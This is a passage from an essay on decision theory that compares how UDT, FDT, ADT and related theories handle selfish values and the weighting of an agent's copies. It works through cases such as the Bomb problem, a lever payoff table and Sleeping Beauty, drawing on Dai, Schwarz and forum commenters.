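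Heighn argues for Left partly by counting cases, since Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. One person who maximises expected utility can fairly assess a risk this way. If the cases are actual copies, the argument works only if enough small savings for some copies can outweigh the death of another, and the combination rule determines whether they can.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, would rather change an agent's values than adopt FDT. He would have a CDT agent in the twin game care about her twin's time in prison. Heighn compares this to improving a chess program by declaring its opening position a win. That is too harsh, since designers may reasonably choose an agent's values to help it do well. But caring about a twin does not help an agent resist blackmail, so Schwarz suggests adding pride or a vengeful streak. To take Left in Bomb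 when there is no simulation, an agent would need another motive, such as loyalty to her earlier plans. FDT agents behave in all these ways without a new value for each problem.

### Values that UDT cannot express

UDT does not accept every utility function, and this is the most serious difficulty for the claim that the rule is simply an input. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) observes that UDT avoids the problems of self-centred values only by assuming that agents do not have such values. The assumption is hidden in the utility function's "type signature", the kind of thing the function evaluates.

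In UDT, a utility function assigns one number to each history of the world. But if A and B are both selfish, the history in which both pull is worth 6 to one and −4 to the other. We would need *centred* histories, which also specify who is "me", to express what they want.

| What the agent cares about | Value of the history in which both pull | Can UDT express it? |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 2 | yes |
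| The total, with B counting double | −2 | yes |
| Only the worst-off copy | −4 | yes |
| Only A | 6 | yes |
| Only me | 6 for A, −4 for B | no |

UDT forces A and B to agree on how good each history is, but they may agree to neglect one of the two copies. If an agent cares only about A, B will accept any loss to help A, because she has the same utility function. Dai wrote in a discussion of Bomb that UDT essentially forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies, but this is too strong, as the fourth row and his own later remark about unequal weights show.

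Caring only about A differs from being selfish, even when the agent is A. Readers of *Where do selfish values come from?* pointed out that an agent can be devoted to a particular person without being that person. One reader imagined an agent whose beneficiary carries it in a backpack. If someone duplicated the agent, both copies could still serve the same person.

In the discussion of Bomb, a commenter proposed a utility function meant to let a selfish person who sees the bomb follow UDT and still pay. It counts only people who failed to commit themselves in advance and then saw a bomb. If she judges policies by her original probabilities, whether this works depends on how she values a history with no such person. If she values that history at $1,000,000, as much as a life without any loss, she should still take Left. If she values it at 0, she should pay, because that policy almost guarantees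 that someone who counts will exist, with a life worth $999,900. Valuing it at 0 also means that she would be glad to find a bomb in the box.

Dai saw nothing wrong with the commenter's proposal, but said that anyone who adopted it would no longer be selfish in the original way. The new selfishness might seem alien to her, so she could reasonably hesitate to adopt it, and while she hesitated UDT would not fit her values. He also doubted that people could make such a commitment binding.

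The same commenter suggested that in simple cases a selfish agent would want to commit to UDT with a utility function that adds up what each copy would selfishly want. For the lever, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2. The equal weights come from self-interest, as in the argument for rewriting selfish values before a split. UDT requires only that the function she chooses not mention "me".

Armstrong's theory, ADT, has a similar difficulty at a different point. It allows selfish utility functions, but Armstrong then needs his extra principle about linked decisions to work out what the copies will do. The decision theory therefore helps determine which combination rule a selfish agent appears to follow. It does not determine whether she is physically or psychologically selfish, and her price for the coupon depends on that.

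UDT excludes agents who care about "me", and other theories of agents exclude different values. AIXI is a theoretical agent that tries to maximise its own rewards. It is defined by a calculation that no computer could carry out, yet it models the world as something a computer could run. In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, a commenter argued that AIXI therefore cannot find itself in its model or understand the idea of a copy of itself. If so, it could not care about its copies, and nobody could give it a rule for weighing their welfare.

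### How much the exclusions settle

UDT rules out self-centred weights but does not choose among the rest. It allows A and B to count equally, B to count double, or A to count a thousand times as much as B. These weights lead to different choices in the lever case, and UDT gives no reason to prefer any of them. UDT is therefore consistent with the claim that a decision theory does not supply the combination rule, but not with the claim that a decision theory works with any values.

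Price's principle that decision theory places no constraint on what an agent cares about would count against UDT here. A defender could reply that self-centred values are irrational. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, one commenter argues that it always makes sense to commit to caring about one's copies, and that rational agents should settle disagreements between their copies by negotiating with themselves. This argument gives a copy a reason to accept shared weights. But A and B could negotiate unequal weights, just as a person can plan consistently while caring more about her forties than her eighties.

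UDT treats the dispute over Sleeping Beauty's odds as a difference in preferences. In the same post, Dai asks whether this is correct and, if so, where such preferences could come from. People have opinions about Beauty's odds, but few have ever had a preference about how to combine the winnings of their copies.

A theory could in principle exclude every rule but one. The commenter who defended shared weights works on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a mathematical theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world. Under this theory, copies of an agent that cares only about its own observations value one another symmetrically. The theory's "monotonicity principle" also limits what such agents can value, and is hard to reconcile with human values. One way to accept the principle would be to say that only an agent's best-off copy matters. Both copies should then pull the lever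 because A would gain 6, even if B stood to lose 4,000. The commenter dislikes this solution and hopes to change the mathematics or apply a different theory to humans.
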